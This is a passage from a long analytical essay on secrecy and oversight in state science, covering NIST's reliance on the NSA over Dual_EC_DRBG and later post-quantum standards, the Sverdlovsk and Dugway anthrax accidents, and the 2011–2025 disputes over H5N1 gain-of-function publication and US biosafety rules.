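They agreed that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA. NIST had only a handful of cryptographers to maintain many standards, and none of them was an expert on elliptic curves when NIST adopted the generator. Felten concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment". NIST staff blamed misplaced trust, an insular committee and poor records. Concerns came up repeatedly, but no one tracked whether they were resolved.

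These are ordinary organizational failures of the kind Vaughan found at NASA, but the NSA's secrecy made them worse. The agency told NIST that it had generated the constants in a secure, classified way. That may have been true, but no one at NIST could check. Secrecy also affected the review, because the reviewers could not read NIST's correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had cleared it, and nobody from the NSA came to their main meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit. Rivest and Felten thought a deliberate back door very likely, while Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs of deliberate sabotage.

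Lack of expertise explains only part of what went wrong. Even without the NSA's knowledge of elliptic curves, NIST could have seen that an interested party should not choose secret constants. Felten pointed out that NIST could have held a public ceremony to generate new ones at random. This would have taken little effort and removed the danger whether or not the NSA was honest. NIST had the legal power to insist on it but did not use that power.

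The advisory committee recommended that NIST hire more experts, work more openly and run competitions where it could. NIST could still seek the NSA's advice, but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". Rivest suggested a staff of about 40 cryptographers and proposed asking the NSA to disclose any other standards it knew to be weak. Preneel wanted all dealings between the two agencies on the public record.

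NIST made some of these changes. By the time of the review, it had hired a specialist in elliptic curves and had begun requiring its standards to acknowledge all contributions from the NSA. NIST (2015) reported to the committee the following February, and in 2016 it published a formal account of how it develops standards. In 2023 it approved additional elliptic curves that outside researchers had designed. However, Congress kept the requirement that NIST consult the NSA.

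### When the NSA's advice was good

The Data Encryption Standard of 1977 is a strong argument against excluding the NSA. The cipher scrambles data with lookup tables called S-boxes. IBM's original tables changed during development, after discussions with the NSA. Neither organization would explain why, and many outsiders suspected a back door.

The explanation emerged around 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a technique called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences pass through the cipher, which can reveal the key. The new S-boxes turned out to resist this attack unusually well. Lipner notes that with its original tables, the cipher would have been much weaker against anyone who knew the technique. The NSA may deserve only part of the credit. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, wrote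 in 1994 that IBM had discovered the technique in 1974 and kept quiet about it after talking to the NSA.

The NSA gave good advice again in the 1990s, when it corrected a flaw in the Secure Hash Algorithm, a method for detecting changes to data. It did not explain the correction, and outsiders did not publish an attack on the original version until 1998.

The NSA had sought a shorter key for the Data Encryption Standard. Felten knew of no technical justification for it, although Lipner thought it made the cipher easier to build into the chips of the time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours. The NSA had therefore protected the cipher against a subtle attack but left it open to anyone with enough computing power, which few other organizations had in the 1970s.

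The NSA gave NIST and its predecessor both good and bad advice without explaining either, so they could not tell which was which. A civilian agency can safely take advice from an intelligence agency if it can test the advice, or if it can design the standard so that bad advice does no harm. Otherwise it is trusting the intelligence agency's good faith, and users cannot know whether that trust is justified.

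### The open competitions

NIST had found a better way to choose a standard before it adopted Dual_EC_DRBG. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to propose a successor to the Data Encryption Standard. They submitted 15 ciphers and attacked one another's designs in public, and in 2000 NIST chose one by two Belgians. The NSA advised on this choice, as it did on Dual_EC_DRBG, but the difference was that hundreds of outsiders could check the result.

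NIST used the same method to prepare for quantum computers. A large one could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, so the agency asked in 2016 for "post-quantum" algorithms, which run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that should also be hard for quantum computers. It accepted 69 submissions. In 2022 a researcher broke one finalist, Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop, and two other researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

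Testing continues with later candidates. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes two attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recovered working keys for a small test version, and a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different route. No deployed system used HAWK. Dual_EC_DRBG also had known flaws before adoption, but they did not disqualify it.

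### Disputes over the NSA in 2025 and 2026

The competition did not end suspicion of the NSA. NIST says it consulted the agency but made the decisions itself, and an NSA official said in 2022 that the new standards contained no back doors. Daniel Bernstein, who had fought the export rules in the 1990s, sued NIST that year for records of its dealings with the NSA. Bernstein, who had designed a competing method for exchanging keys, has also accused NIST of overestimating the security of one version of Kyber, the winning method. NIST disagrees. Still, a member of the public should not have had to sue for records that Preneel had wanted published eight years earlier.

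Kyber, now called ML-KEM, gives the NSA less opportunity for a hidden trick than Dual_EC_DRBG did, because a mostly European team designed it and it has no fixed constants like P and Q from an unexplained source. The current dispute is about whether to use ML-KEM alone or in a "hybrid" with an older elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both. Many engineers prefer hybrids. The NSA does not require them for classified systems, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been debating whether to standardize ML-KEM alone for web connections. Since October 2025, Bernstein has argued in a series of posts on the cr.yp.to blog, including *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026), that the NSA is using its buying power to promote the weaker choice. Supporters of standardizing ML-KEM alone answer that the proposal adds an option without forbidding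 hybrids, and that simpler systems have fewer bugs.

Both sides could cite events from late 2026. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic published research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. That supports keeping a second layer. Two days later the NSA announced that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in encryption now in use, and urged a faster move to post-quantum methods. If the weaknesses affect elliptic curves, as several experts suspect, the second layer adds less protection than its supporters had hoped.

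After the announcement, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but named no affected algorithms. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, observes that the public was getting its most useful technical information from the NSA, an agency many cryptographers distrust. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. No public evidence settles this question. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said only that the flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, and that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose.

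*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and wants to see important findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make these decisions because code-breaking is a huge national security issue. Castro argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limits on finding flaws would leave Americans more exposed to attack.

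There is a good case for a short delay while companies replace broken encryption. A lasting clearance rule would be harder to defend, because AI companies have become some of the best outside testers of proposed standards. If their researchers had to take results like the HAWK attack to the NSA first, NIST could again depend on the NSA to tell it which algorithms are weak.

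## Anthrax accidents at a Soviet and an American military laboratory

Outside cryptographers found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the algorithm. When a military laboratory has an accident, outsiders have nothing similar to study. They usually learn of it only if the laboratory discloses it or the damage spreads beyond the site.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet weapons plant and killed about 68 people. The government hid the cause for 13 years. From 2004 to 2015 an American Army laboratory shipped live anthrax to customers who expected dead spores. No one appears to have fallen ill, and the Pentagon announced the mistake within a week of hearing about it.

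*Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, mostly infects grazing animals. It forms spores that can survive in soil for decades. People can catch anthrax through the skin, by eating infected meat or, most dangerously, by breathing in spores.

### The release from Compound 19

Compound 19 was a military base in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, an article by scientists who studied the accident, the military opened a laboratory there in 1949, when the site was still outside the city. In the 1960s the Ministry of Defense upgraded it to make tons of anthrax spores, although the city had grown around it by then. The plant kept running after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such production.

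On April 2, 1979, the day crew removed two filters from the exhaust of a drying machine to check them. The night crew did not get the message and started the machine. Another filter clogged and burst, and spores blew out of a chimney for about three hours while the crew shut the process down. The crew's leader told the base commander, who told the ministry in Moscow, which ordered him to keep quiet. Reporting within the military worked, but the civilian hospitals that needed the information never received it.

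No one had warned the pathologist Faina Abramova to look for anthrax when she found it during an autopsy. Her younger colleague Lev Grinberg asked where in "our godforsaken Sverdlovsk" there could be anthrax, according to an extract from David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* on AbeBooks. Laboratory tests confirmed the diagnosis on April 11, nine days after the release.

The delay probably led to more deaths. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 people who died of anthrax, at least 30 of whom fell ill on or after April 11. Antibiotics can prevent the disease in people who have inhaled spores, so an immediate warning to everyone downwind could have saved some of the 30. They would have needed to take the drugs for a long time, because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks.

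The researchers based the list of 66 on 68 names that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. They removed three people whose tissue samples did not support the diagnosis and added an unidentified man. The full toll is uncertain. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a review of such cases, mentions witnesses who put it at about 105.

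### What the authorities told doctors and families

Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Police shot stray dogs, fire crews washed buildings and trees, and guards at highway checkpoints burned uninspected meat. Medical teams gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, although anthrax does not spread from person to person. Many victims had breathed in the spores at work, so their colleagues were in more danger than their families. Of the patients Meselson's team later identified, 18 worked at one ceramics factory.

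Some measures helped the people at risk. From mid-April, clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 adults in the district where most of the patients lived, and about 80 percent received at least one dose. But the authorities could not warn people about the air without revealing where the spores had come from.

Viktor Romanenko, a local public health researcher, knew from the timing and pattern of the cases that the source was airborne. In the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought* (2021), he recalled of the story blaming meat, "We all understood that this was utter nonsense." He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB agents took medical records from his office. One victim's relative told CBS News her family had heard that everyone who had been in contact with the victim would die too.

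The KGB also confiscated hospital records. According to the KGB's later account, the Soviet government had the documents on the outbreak destroyed in December 1990, after newspapers began asking about it. State security thus had extensive authority over civilian medicine in Sverdlovsk, although the city's doctors had no say in how Compound 19 was run.

### How the meat story convinced outsiders

In October 1979, a Russian émigré newspaper in West Germany reported a germ accident. American intelligence analysts went back to satellite images from that spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. They soon concluded that the base had released anthrax. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he was skeptical.

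*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) explains why Meselson's doubts were reasonable. People had kept dying for weeks, but experts thought inhaled anthrax killed within days. U.S. intelligence analysts therefore supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from infected cattle. Meselson saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which gave him a reason to distrust the analysts' sources. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time also reported noticing nothing unusual. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge turned out to be unsubstantiated.

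The analysts correctly identified the cause but got some details wrong. A CIA memorandum cited the almost exclusive use of soldiers in the response as evidence of a weapons accident. Meselson and his colleagues later found that the military had taken little or no part in the public health work.

In 1986, after repeated requests, Meselson went to Moscow and met four physicians who had treated patients or investigated the outbreak. Two of them toured the United States in 1988 and presented a detailed account of 96 cases. Of these, 79 were intestinal, 64 of them fatal, and 17 were skin infections, none fatal. The account seemed credible because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and veterinarians had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, had already judged the Soviet account "very likely to be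 true". Meselson called it "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

Meselson kept asking to see the city rather than simply taking the Soviet government's word. In his memo *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), he described renewing an earlier request to visit the country. But he and Lederberg were judging the consistency of a story using facts the Soviet government had chosen. Meselson later said that one can "concoct a completely crazy story and make it plausible". Scientists are good at finding errors in one another's data, but this skill helps little when someone has withheld the data that would expose the error. American secrecy made the problem worse, because few outside scientists could see the intelligence that contradicted the Soviet account.

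### Mapping the victims

Meselson finally led a team to the city in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. Without the hospital records, the researchers had to identify cases from the compensation list, gravestones, surviving hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their families to learn where each patient had been in early April 1979.

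The team had home and work addresses for 66 patients, including some survivors, and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Contaminated meat could hardly have produced this pattern, since people at the same factory would have shopped and eaten in different places.

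Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere helped to date the release. They had attended army reserve classes at Compound 32, next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday, April 2, and the men went home each evening, so they had probably breathed in the spores during the day that week. Wind records from the city's airport point to April 2, the only day between the start of the classes and the first illnesses when the wind blew along the strip. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of the readings showed wind from that direction.

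Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometers from the base, with the first confirmed deaths on April 5. These deaths had been among the best evidence for the claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak, but mapping them showed that the animals and the people had inhaled spores from the same cloud.

A Russian official objected that a leak from Compound 19 should have made many more people ill close to the base than farther away. The researchers answered with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. In this model, the dose at the center of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 300 meters and 3 kilometers downwind. But the cloud also spreads sideways and reaches more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of 4.

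Tissue that Abramova and Grinberg had kept from their autopsies supported the map, because it showed the damage around the lungs that inhaled anthrax causes. Experiments on monkeys, some from the 1950s, had shown that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, which explained the late deaths. The meat theory and the analysts' two-part theory had both wrongly assumed that inhaled spores would cause illness sooner.

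The study did not settle what Compound 19 was doing or how the leak happened. The researchers estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts insisted that the release must have involved pounds. In the account of the missing filters, a night crew was at fault, but the wind and the reservists' schedule suggest a daytime release. The location of the source is hard to dispute, however, and the team established it without entering the base.

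Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. He said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible for the accident. But according to Wampler and Blanton, a Russian general was still denying it in 1998, and the survivors apparently never received the larger pensions Yeltsin had promised. The accident did not set the weapons program back much. The Soviet government built a replacement anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could produce an estimated 300 tons in 220 days.

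### Two defectors and a prosecution

Much of the Soviet program belonged to Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1974 that officially did civilian biotechnology. It employed more than 30,000 people, many at institutes and factories that also did civilian work. The military readily gave it money and orders, but information about the weapons work did not leave the organization.

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He could not safely report to anyone in the Soviet Union that the government was breaking the treaty, because the officials he answered to were running the program. In October 1989, he defected to Britain during a business trip to Paris. He told British intelligence that the program was much larger than Western agencies had suspected and included work on antibiotic-resistant plague.

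Even then, the public did not find out. Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites, where their hosts hid much of the evidence. One host was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, later known as Ken Alibek. He has said he believed the United States had a similar program until he toured American sites that December and found none. He left for the United States in 1992.

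Alibek told PBS Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk* that workers at Compound 19 had forgotten to replace a filter. He had not worked there, so his account was secondhand, but he knew the wider program as well as almost anyone. He and Pasechnik both had to leave their country to speak, and they first told foreign intelligence officers. Their disclosures helped other governments put pressure on Moscow but came more than a decade too late to help the people of Sverdlovsk.

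Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the main Soviet institute for chemical weapons. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that Russia had developed a new class of nerve agents, which became known as Novichok, while negotiating a treaty to ban chemical weapons. Security officers arrested Mirzayanov the next month, and prosecutors charged him with revealing state secrets. The court tried him behind closed doors in early 1994, partly under secrecy rules that were themselves secret.

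Prosecutors dropped the case that March, after protests from Russian journalists and foreign scientists. Mirzayanov had lost his job and spent time in prison, but he had published his warning in Russia and gone free. This would hardly have been possible in 1979. Secrecy laws had changed less than the press, which supports the view that press freedom matters at least as much as the formal separation of research from state security.

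### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground is an Army test site in the Utah desert. From 2004 to 2015 its Life Sciences Division grew anthrax, killed it with gamma radiation and supplied it to laboratories developing defenses against biological attack. The same division that killed the anthrax also tested each batch for surviving spores and then issued a "death certificate". It prepared and certified 86 batches in this way.

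On May 22, 2015, a private company told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that it had found live spores in a shipment. The CDC and the Agriculture Department license American laboratories, including military ones, to handle the most dangerous pathogens. CDC inspectors were at Dugway within days. Only 33 of the 86 batches remained in stock. Dugway retested them with a new CDC method and found live spores in 17.

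The known scale of the problem grew for months, partly because recipients had passed samples on to other laboratories. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, gives the final count as 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors in all 50 states and nine foreign countries.

A Pentagon review in July 2015 concluded that Dugway's main failure was in its testing. Radiation does not always kill every spore, and damaged spores may recover slowly, so a test soon after irradiation can miss them. Dugway also tested only 5 percent of each sample, the smallest share among the four military laboratories that handled anthrax, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. If a sample contained ten live spores scattered at random, testing 5 percent of it would miss them all about 60 percent of the time.

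Any laboratory would find it difficult to confirm that anthrax spores are dead, because it can be certain that a batch contains no live ones only by testing all of it, which uses up the batch. The CDC, a civilian agency, had made a similar mistake in Atlanta in June 2014, when it may have exposed about 70 of its workers to anthrax that had not been fully killed. Dugway, however, kept making the mistake for more than a decade.

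### The inquiries

In the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), investigators blamed gaps in the science, weak institutions and a "culture of complacency" at Dugway that dated from at least 2008. They found that managers had repeatedly failed to investigate mishaps, including some that involved shipments to customers, and had blamed outsiders or played down the incidents in reports to headquarters. Some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared the records used to certify that spores were dead.

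The investigators identified twelve people whom the Army should consider holding accountable: five leaders (two of them former Dugway commanders), four people with oversight duties and three technicians. But they did not find that any one person or failure had caused the shipments. That conclusion was cautious given the evidence of manipulated records, but gaps in the science made it hard to prove that better management would have prevented the error.

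Dugway's behavior fits Scott Sagan's argument about military units and their reputations. It also shows how structural secrecy can arise without classification, because managers sent reassuring reports up the hierarchy. The Army's summary of the inquiry mentions no employee who raised an alarm about live spores, although American law gives cleared staff some protection for doing so.

Inspectors could have noticed the problem, but they came only every two or three years and usually announced their visits. They checked written procedures and the state of the building but did not review how Dugway produced its anthrax. *Evaluation of DoD Biological Safety and Security Implementation* (2016), which the Pentagon's Inspector General had begun before the Dugway discovery, found wider problems. The services used different standards, some inspectors lacked training, and no one made sure that faults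 stayed fixed. The Inspector General concluded that these failures had put public health at risk, whereas the Army's investigators had said that the shipments did not.

During its visit in August 2015, the Army's own team also found contamination outside the sealed equipment in a Dugway laboratory and notified the CDC. The CDC inspected again and suspended Dugway's registration for anthrax on August 28. Three days later it extended the suspension to all the dangerous agents on the federal list.

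### Testing and research after 2015

In 2016 the Army transferred Dugway's biological unit to the Edgewood Chemical Biological Center in Maryland, whose staff had more experience with dangerous agents. This created a conflict of interest, because Edgewood developed defensive equipment, such as detectors, that the Dugway unit tested. In 2018 GAO warned that Edgewood might influence the tests or put its own products first, and that the Army had no adequate rules to prevent this. The Army had kept its chemical testing separate to avoid such a conflict.

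The warning concerned tests of equipment, while Dugway's original failure was letting the unit that killed the spores also certify that they were dead. Still, the Army responded to a failure of checking by placing testers under the developers whose work they tested.

The Army accepted the criticism. In August 2019 it moved the testing unit into a different directorate at the Maryland center, away from the researchers who developed the products. The move put some distance between testers and developers, but both still answered to the same center. GAO closed this recommendation and its three others as implemented. The program office that had distributed the anthrax also stopped producing, storing and shipping such material, which was a more reliable fix for the original problem. *BTD Begins Testing with Live Bio-agent* (Vogel, 2021) reported that live-agent testing resumed at Dugway in May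 2021, for the first time since 2015.

### Why Dugway's failure came out

An outside company that was a customer of Dugway discovered the problem there, and Compound 19 had no such customers. Complaining only to Dugway might have achieved little, because its managers had a record of blaming outsiders. The company told the CDC, which had the legal power to enter the base and close the laboratory. Sverdlovsk's health officials had reached the right conclusion about the leak in 1979, but no law or agency let them act on it.

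One news service obtained a draft of the Pentagon's review before its release, but reporters did not discover the shipments. The threat of press exposure probably mattered more than the reporting itself, since the Pentagon could not expect to keep a problem in 50 states quiet for long. In the Soviet Union, journalists helped reopen the Sverdlovsk case in 1990, after Gorbachev loosened censorship.

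The Army also had much less to hide than the Soviet military. The Army's anthrax work was legal and defensive, and the shipments had apparently harmed no one, whereas the truth about Sverdlovsk included dozens of deaths and a treaty violation.

An earlier accident at Dugway suggests how much this matters. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near the base after an aircraft sprayed VX, a nerve agent, in an open-air weapons test. The Army at first denied responsibility, then paid compensation but never fully accepted blame. A 1970 Army laboratory report linking the deaths to nerve agent did not become public until 1998. The free press and independent courts that the United States already had in 1968 did not make the Army candid, but they limited what it could conceal. A Utah senator disclosed the test about a week after it took place, and public anger helped end open-air testing of such weapons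 the following year.

Secrecy and the scale of the harm therefore explain much of the difference between Sverdlovsk and Dugway, but the CDC's authority had a separate effect.

Outside customers were a limited safeguard. Dugway's spores reached 194 laboratories and contractors before the company's report led to a full check. The recipients had little reason to test the spores, because Dugway had certified them as dead and federal rules did not require laboratories to register to hold dead anthrax.

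## The H5N1 bird flu papers and American rules on dangerous biology, 2011 to 2026

The military ran the laboratories in Sverdlovsk and at Dugway, but the experiments that alarmed security officials in 2011 were civilian. Two university groups had done them with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, and both groups wanted to publish their results.

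Gain-of-function experiments give a virus or other organism a property it did not have before. *Gain-of-Function Debate*, by the Dutch political scientist Koos van der Bruggen (2015), describes them as daily practice in modern biology, and most cause no concern. The dispute is about the few experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species.

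H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has rarely infected people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his group had made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. He called one step of the work "really, really stupid". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the Universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had a similar result. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

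### What the safety reviews covered

Fouchier had followed the rules. His laboratory had raised its containment level for the project, and American officials had reviewed the proposal with outside experts. The Dutch environment ministry had issued a permit for the genetic modification. In February 2011 the American CDC had also inspected the Rotterdam laboratory, because the project ran under an American contract.

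None of these reviewers had to decide whether the results should be public, as the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament in a February 2012 letter included in the Dutch government's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). The permit depended on whether the work would endanger people or the environment, not on whether the research or its publication was desirable.

The Netherlands also had a code of conduct on the misuse of biology, issued by its academy of sciences in 2007, and Fouchier had sat on the code's advisory board. Van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, said in an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* that Fouchier had used it when starting the project and believed his work complied. Van der Bruggen did not think this was hypocritical. The code was meant to make scientists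 think about misuse, but it could not tell them whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

### The American board changes its mind

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the American government on biological research that others could misuse. Most of its voting members were scientists from outside the government, and NIH ran its office. NIH asked the board about the two papers only after the researchers had written them.

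In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never advised withholding part of a paper. The advice had no legal force, but the researchers accepted it under protest. In January 2012 flu scientists announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of work, but the halt lasted a year.

Withholding details proved hard to organize. Health laboratories in countries with H5N1 outbreaks had a good claim to see the missing passages, so someone would have had to keep them and decide who could read them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February saw no quick way to arrange this and preferred to publish everything after a delay. With passages removed, the work might also have lost its exemption from American export controls as fundamental research.

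On March 30 the board reversed itself after reading revised manuscripts, questioning the authors and hearing a classified briefing from intelligence officials. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, but only 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting's agenda and speakers to produce this result.

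Whether or not Osterholm was right, the arrangement gave him reason for suspicion. NIH had paid for the experiments, ran the office of the board that judged them, and then decided whether to accept the board's advice. Most of the board's members were outsiders who could argue with the sponsor, which was not true of the NSA's reviewers of cryptography papers. Even so, the board split two to one over a paper that, less than four months earlier, it had wanted to cut. This supports Wallerstein's 1982 warning that dangerous papers would be harder to recognize in other sciences than in cryptography.

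### A license to send a manuscript

The American argument surprised the Dutch government. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop the paper, but the only legal tool they could find was export control. A 2009 European Union regulation required a license to export listed pathogens and technical information about them. It exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

Fouchier at first said he would submit the paper to *Science* without a license, for which he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, but he then applied under protest. On April 23, 2012, the Dutch government brought thirty specialists in health, science and security to The Hague, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from both journals, and officials from countries such as Indonesia and Vietnam. A later letter from the government says the meeting was not meant to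 reach conclusions. Four days after the meeting, the trade minister, Henk Bleker, granted the license, citing among other things the American board's new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Erasmus sued anyway, to establish that a scientific paper did not need a license. It argued that the work was basic research, because Fouchier wanted to understand how flu spreads among mammals, and that his methods were already well known. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the judges held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal" and therefore went beyond basic research. They added that courts should read the exemptions narrowly and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work qualified.

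The ruling would have mattered across Europe, since the regulation applied in every member state. Fouchier thought that hundreds of papers a year would need licenses. He also pointed out that the list was arbitrary, since it included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses such as H5N1 but did not name H7N9, a new strain that had killed 43 people in China that year. He therefore expected the ruling not to affect his planned work on H7N9.

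In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without deciding who was right. It held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Erasmus had already received its license and had nothing left to gain. The government took this as support for its approach. But Van der Bruggen thought the basis for licensing papers was still unclear, and that a researcher who wanted an answer would have to go to court before applying for a license or after being refused one. He doubted that anyone would dare to test the rule by publishing without a license.

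Neither court explained how far the export license requirement reached. A paper in a Dutch journal is not formally an export, but foreigners can read it online within minutes. Fouchier had announced his main finding in Malta before anyone mentioned a license, and he later stopped discussing the disputed details in public.

### Why both governments acted so late

The United States had an expert board, but the board had no power to stop a paper from being published. Dutch law could stop publication, though the Netherlands had no standing board to advise on using it. In both countries, the question of misuse came up only after the research was finished.

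Under the 1985 directive, agencies were to consider classification before awarding a grant, but NIH had treated the H5N1 project as public health research and left it unclassified. By late 2011 classification was hardly an option, because Fouchier and his group worked in a foreign hospital, held no American clearances and had already described their result at a conference.

Dutch ministers conceded much of this in another letter to parliament in September 2012. They said the government had no policy for dual-use research at any stage, from application to publication. It also had no complete list of the places that kept dangerous pathogens, although the cabinet had decided in 2008 that the country needed a comprehensive system.

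The Dutch academy of sciences then proposed a small permanent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project, including when they applied for funding. The government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying that the export control office and a new Biosecurity Office had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that dual-use research raises more questions than exports do, and that neither office is independent of the government. His second objection is stronger, because a licensing office can learn some virology but cannot easily give neutral advice to a scientist whose application it may later refuse.

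Security officials became involved late, which benefited science because nobody shaped the research in secret. But by then the only choice was between publishing everything and suppressing a finished study. A reviewer at the funding stage could have asked for a safer experiment.

### The arguments over the papers

Supporters of the research said that health officials who knew which mutations to look for could watch for them in wild birds and prepare vaccines early. Critics replied that a virus in nature might not behave as it had in the laboratory, and that nobody could be sure a vaccine made in advance would work. The benefit was real but uncertain, and it depended on surveillance in the countries where the virus was spreading, which is a reason to share the details widely, if at all.

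The board originally worried that terrorists or a rogue scientist could use the details. Fouchier answered that the methods were well known. This was only partly convincing, because known methods can still produce a new result, and the paper showed that this combination worked. His legal position was also hard to reconcile with his public statements. Van der Bruggen noticed that Fouchier called the work fundamental when he wanted the exemption, but said elsewhere that it was meant to help prevent or treat bird flu.

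Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins, raised a more general objection to the Dutch license. Export rules had applied to tangible things such as cells and animals, and he found it odd to apply them to experiments in a manuscript. The rules did cover technical information, so the court had some basis for its view. But Pekosz's objection had merit, because license officers are used to judging a shipment by who will receive it, and anyone can read a journal article.

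After 2012 the argument shifted from terrorism to accidents. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1-in-10,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier answered that they had relied on accidents in laboratories unlike his, and that his precautions made the risk many orders of magnitude smaller. The estimates were too far apart to be of much use to a funder. They differed partly because good records of accidents and near misses were scarce, so neither side could check its assumptions against much experience.

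### American rules from 2014 to 2025

Accidents also prompted the next American rule. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, found forgotten vials of live smallpox and shipped a dangerous flu strain by mistake. That October, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on flu and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before paying for them. Only a few projects went through the review. The department did not name the reviewers or publish their reasoning, and critics including Lipsitch objected. The work was unclassified and the reviewers belonged to a civilian department, so the secrecy of the review had little to do with state security.

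The Covid pandemic and concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan led to a broader policy in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the policy would have sent more experiments to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal that many scientists had opposed. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that Lipsitch gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would still not get detailed information about the risky projects.

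The 2024 policy never really operated. On May 5, 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and told the White House science office to replace the policy. NIH said in its *Implementation Update* that it would refuse new applications for such work, and told grantees to check their own projects for it. A further notice, also titled *Implementation Update* (2025), set out how NIH would end or suspend those projects.

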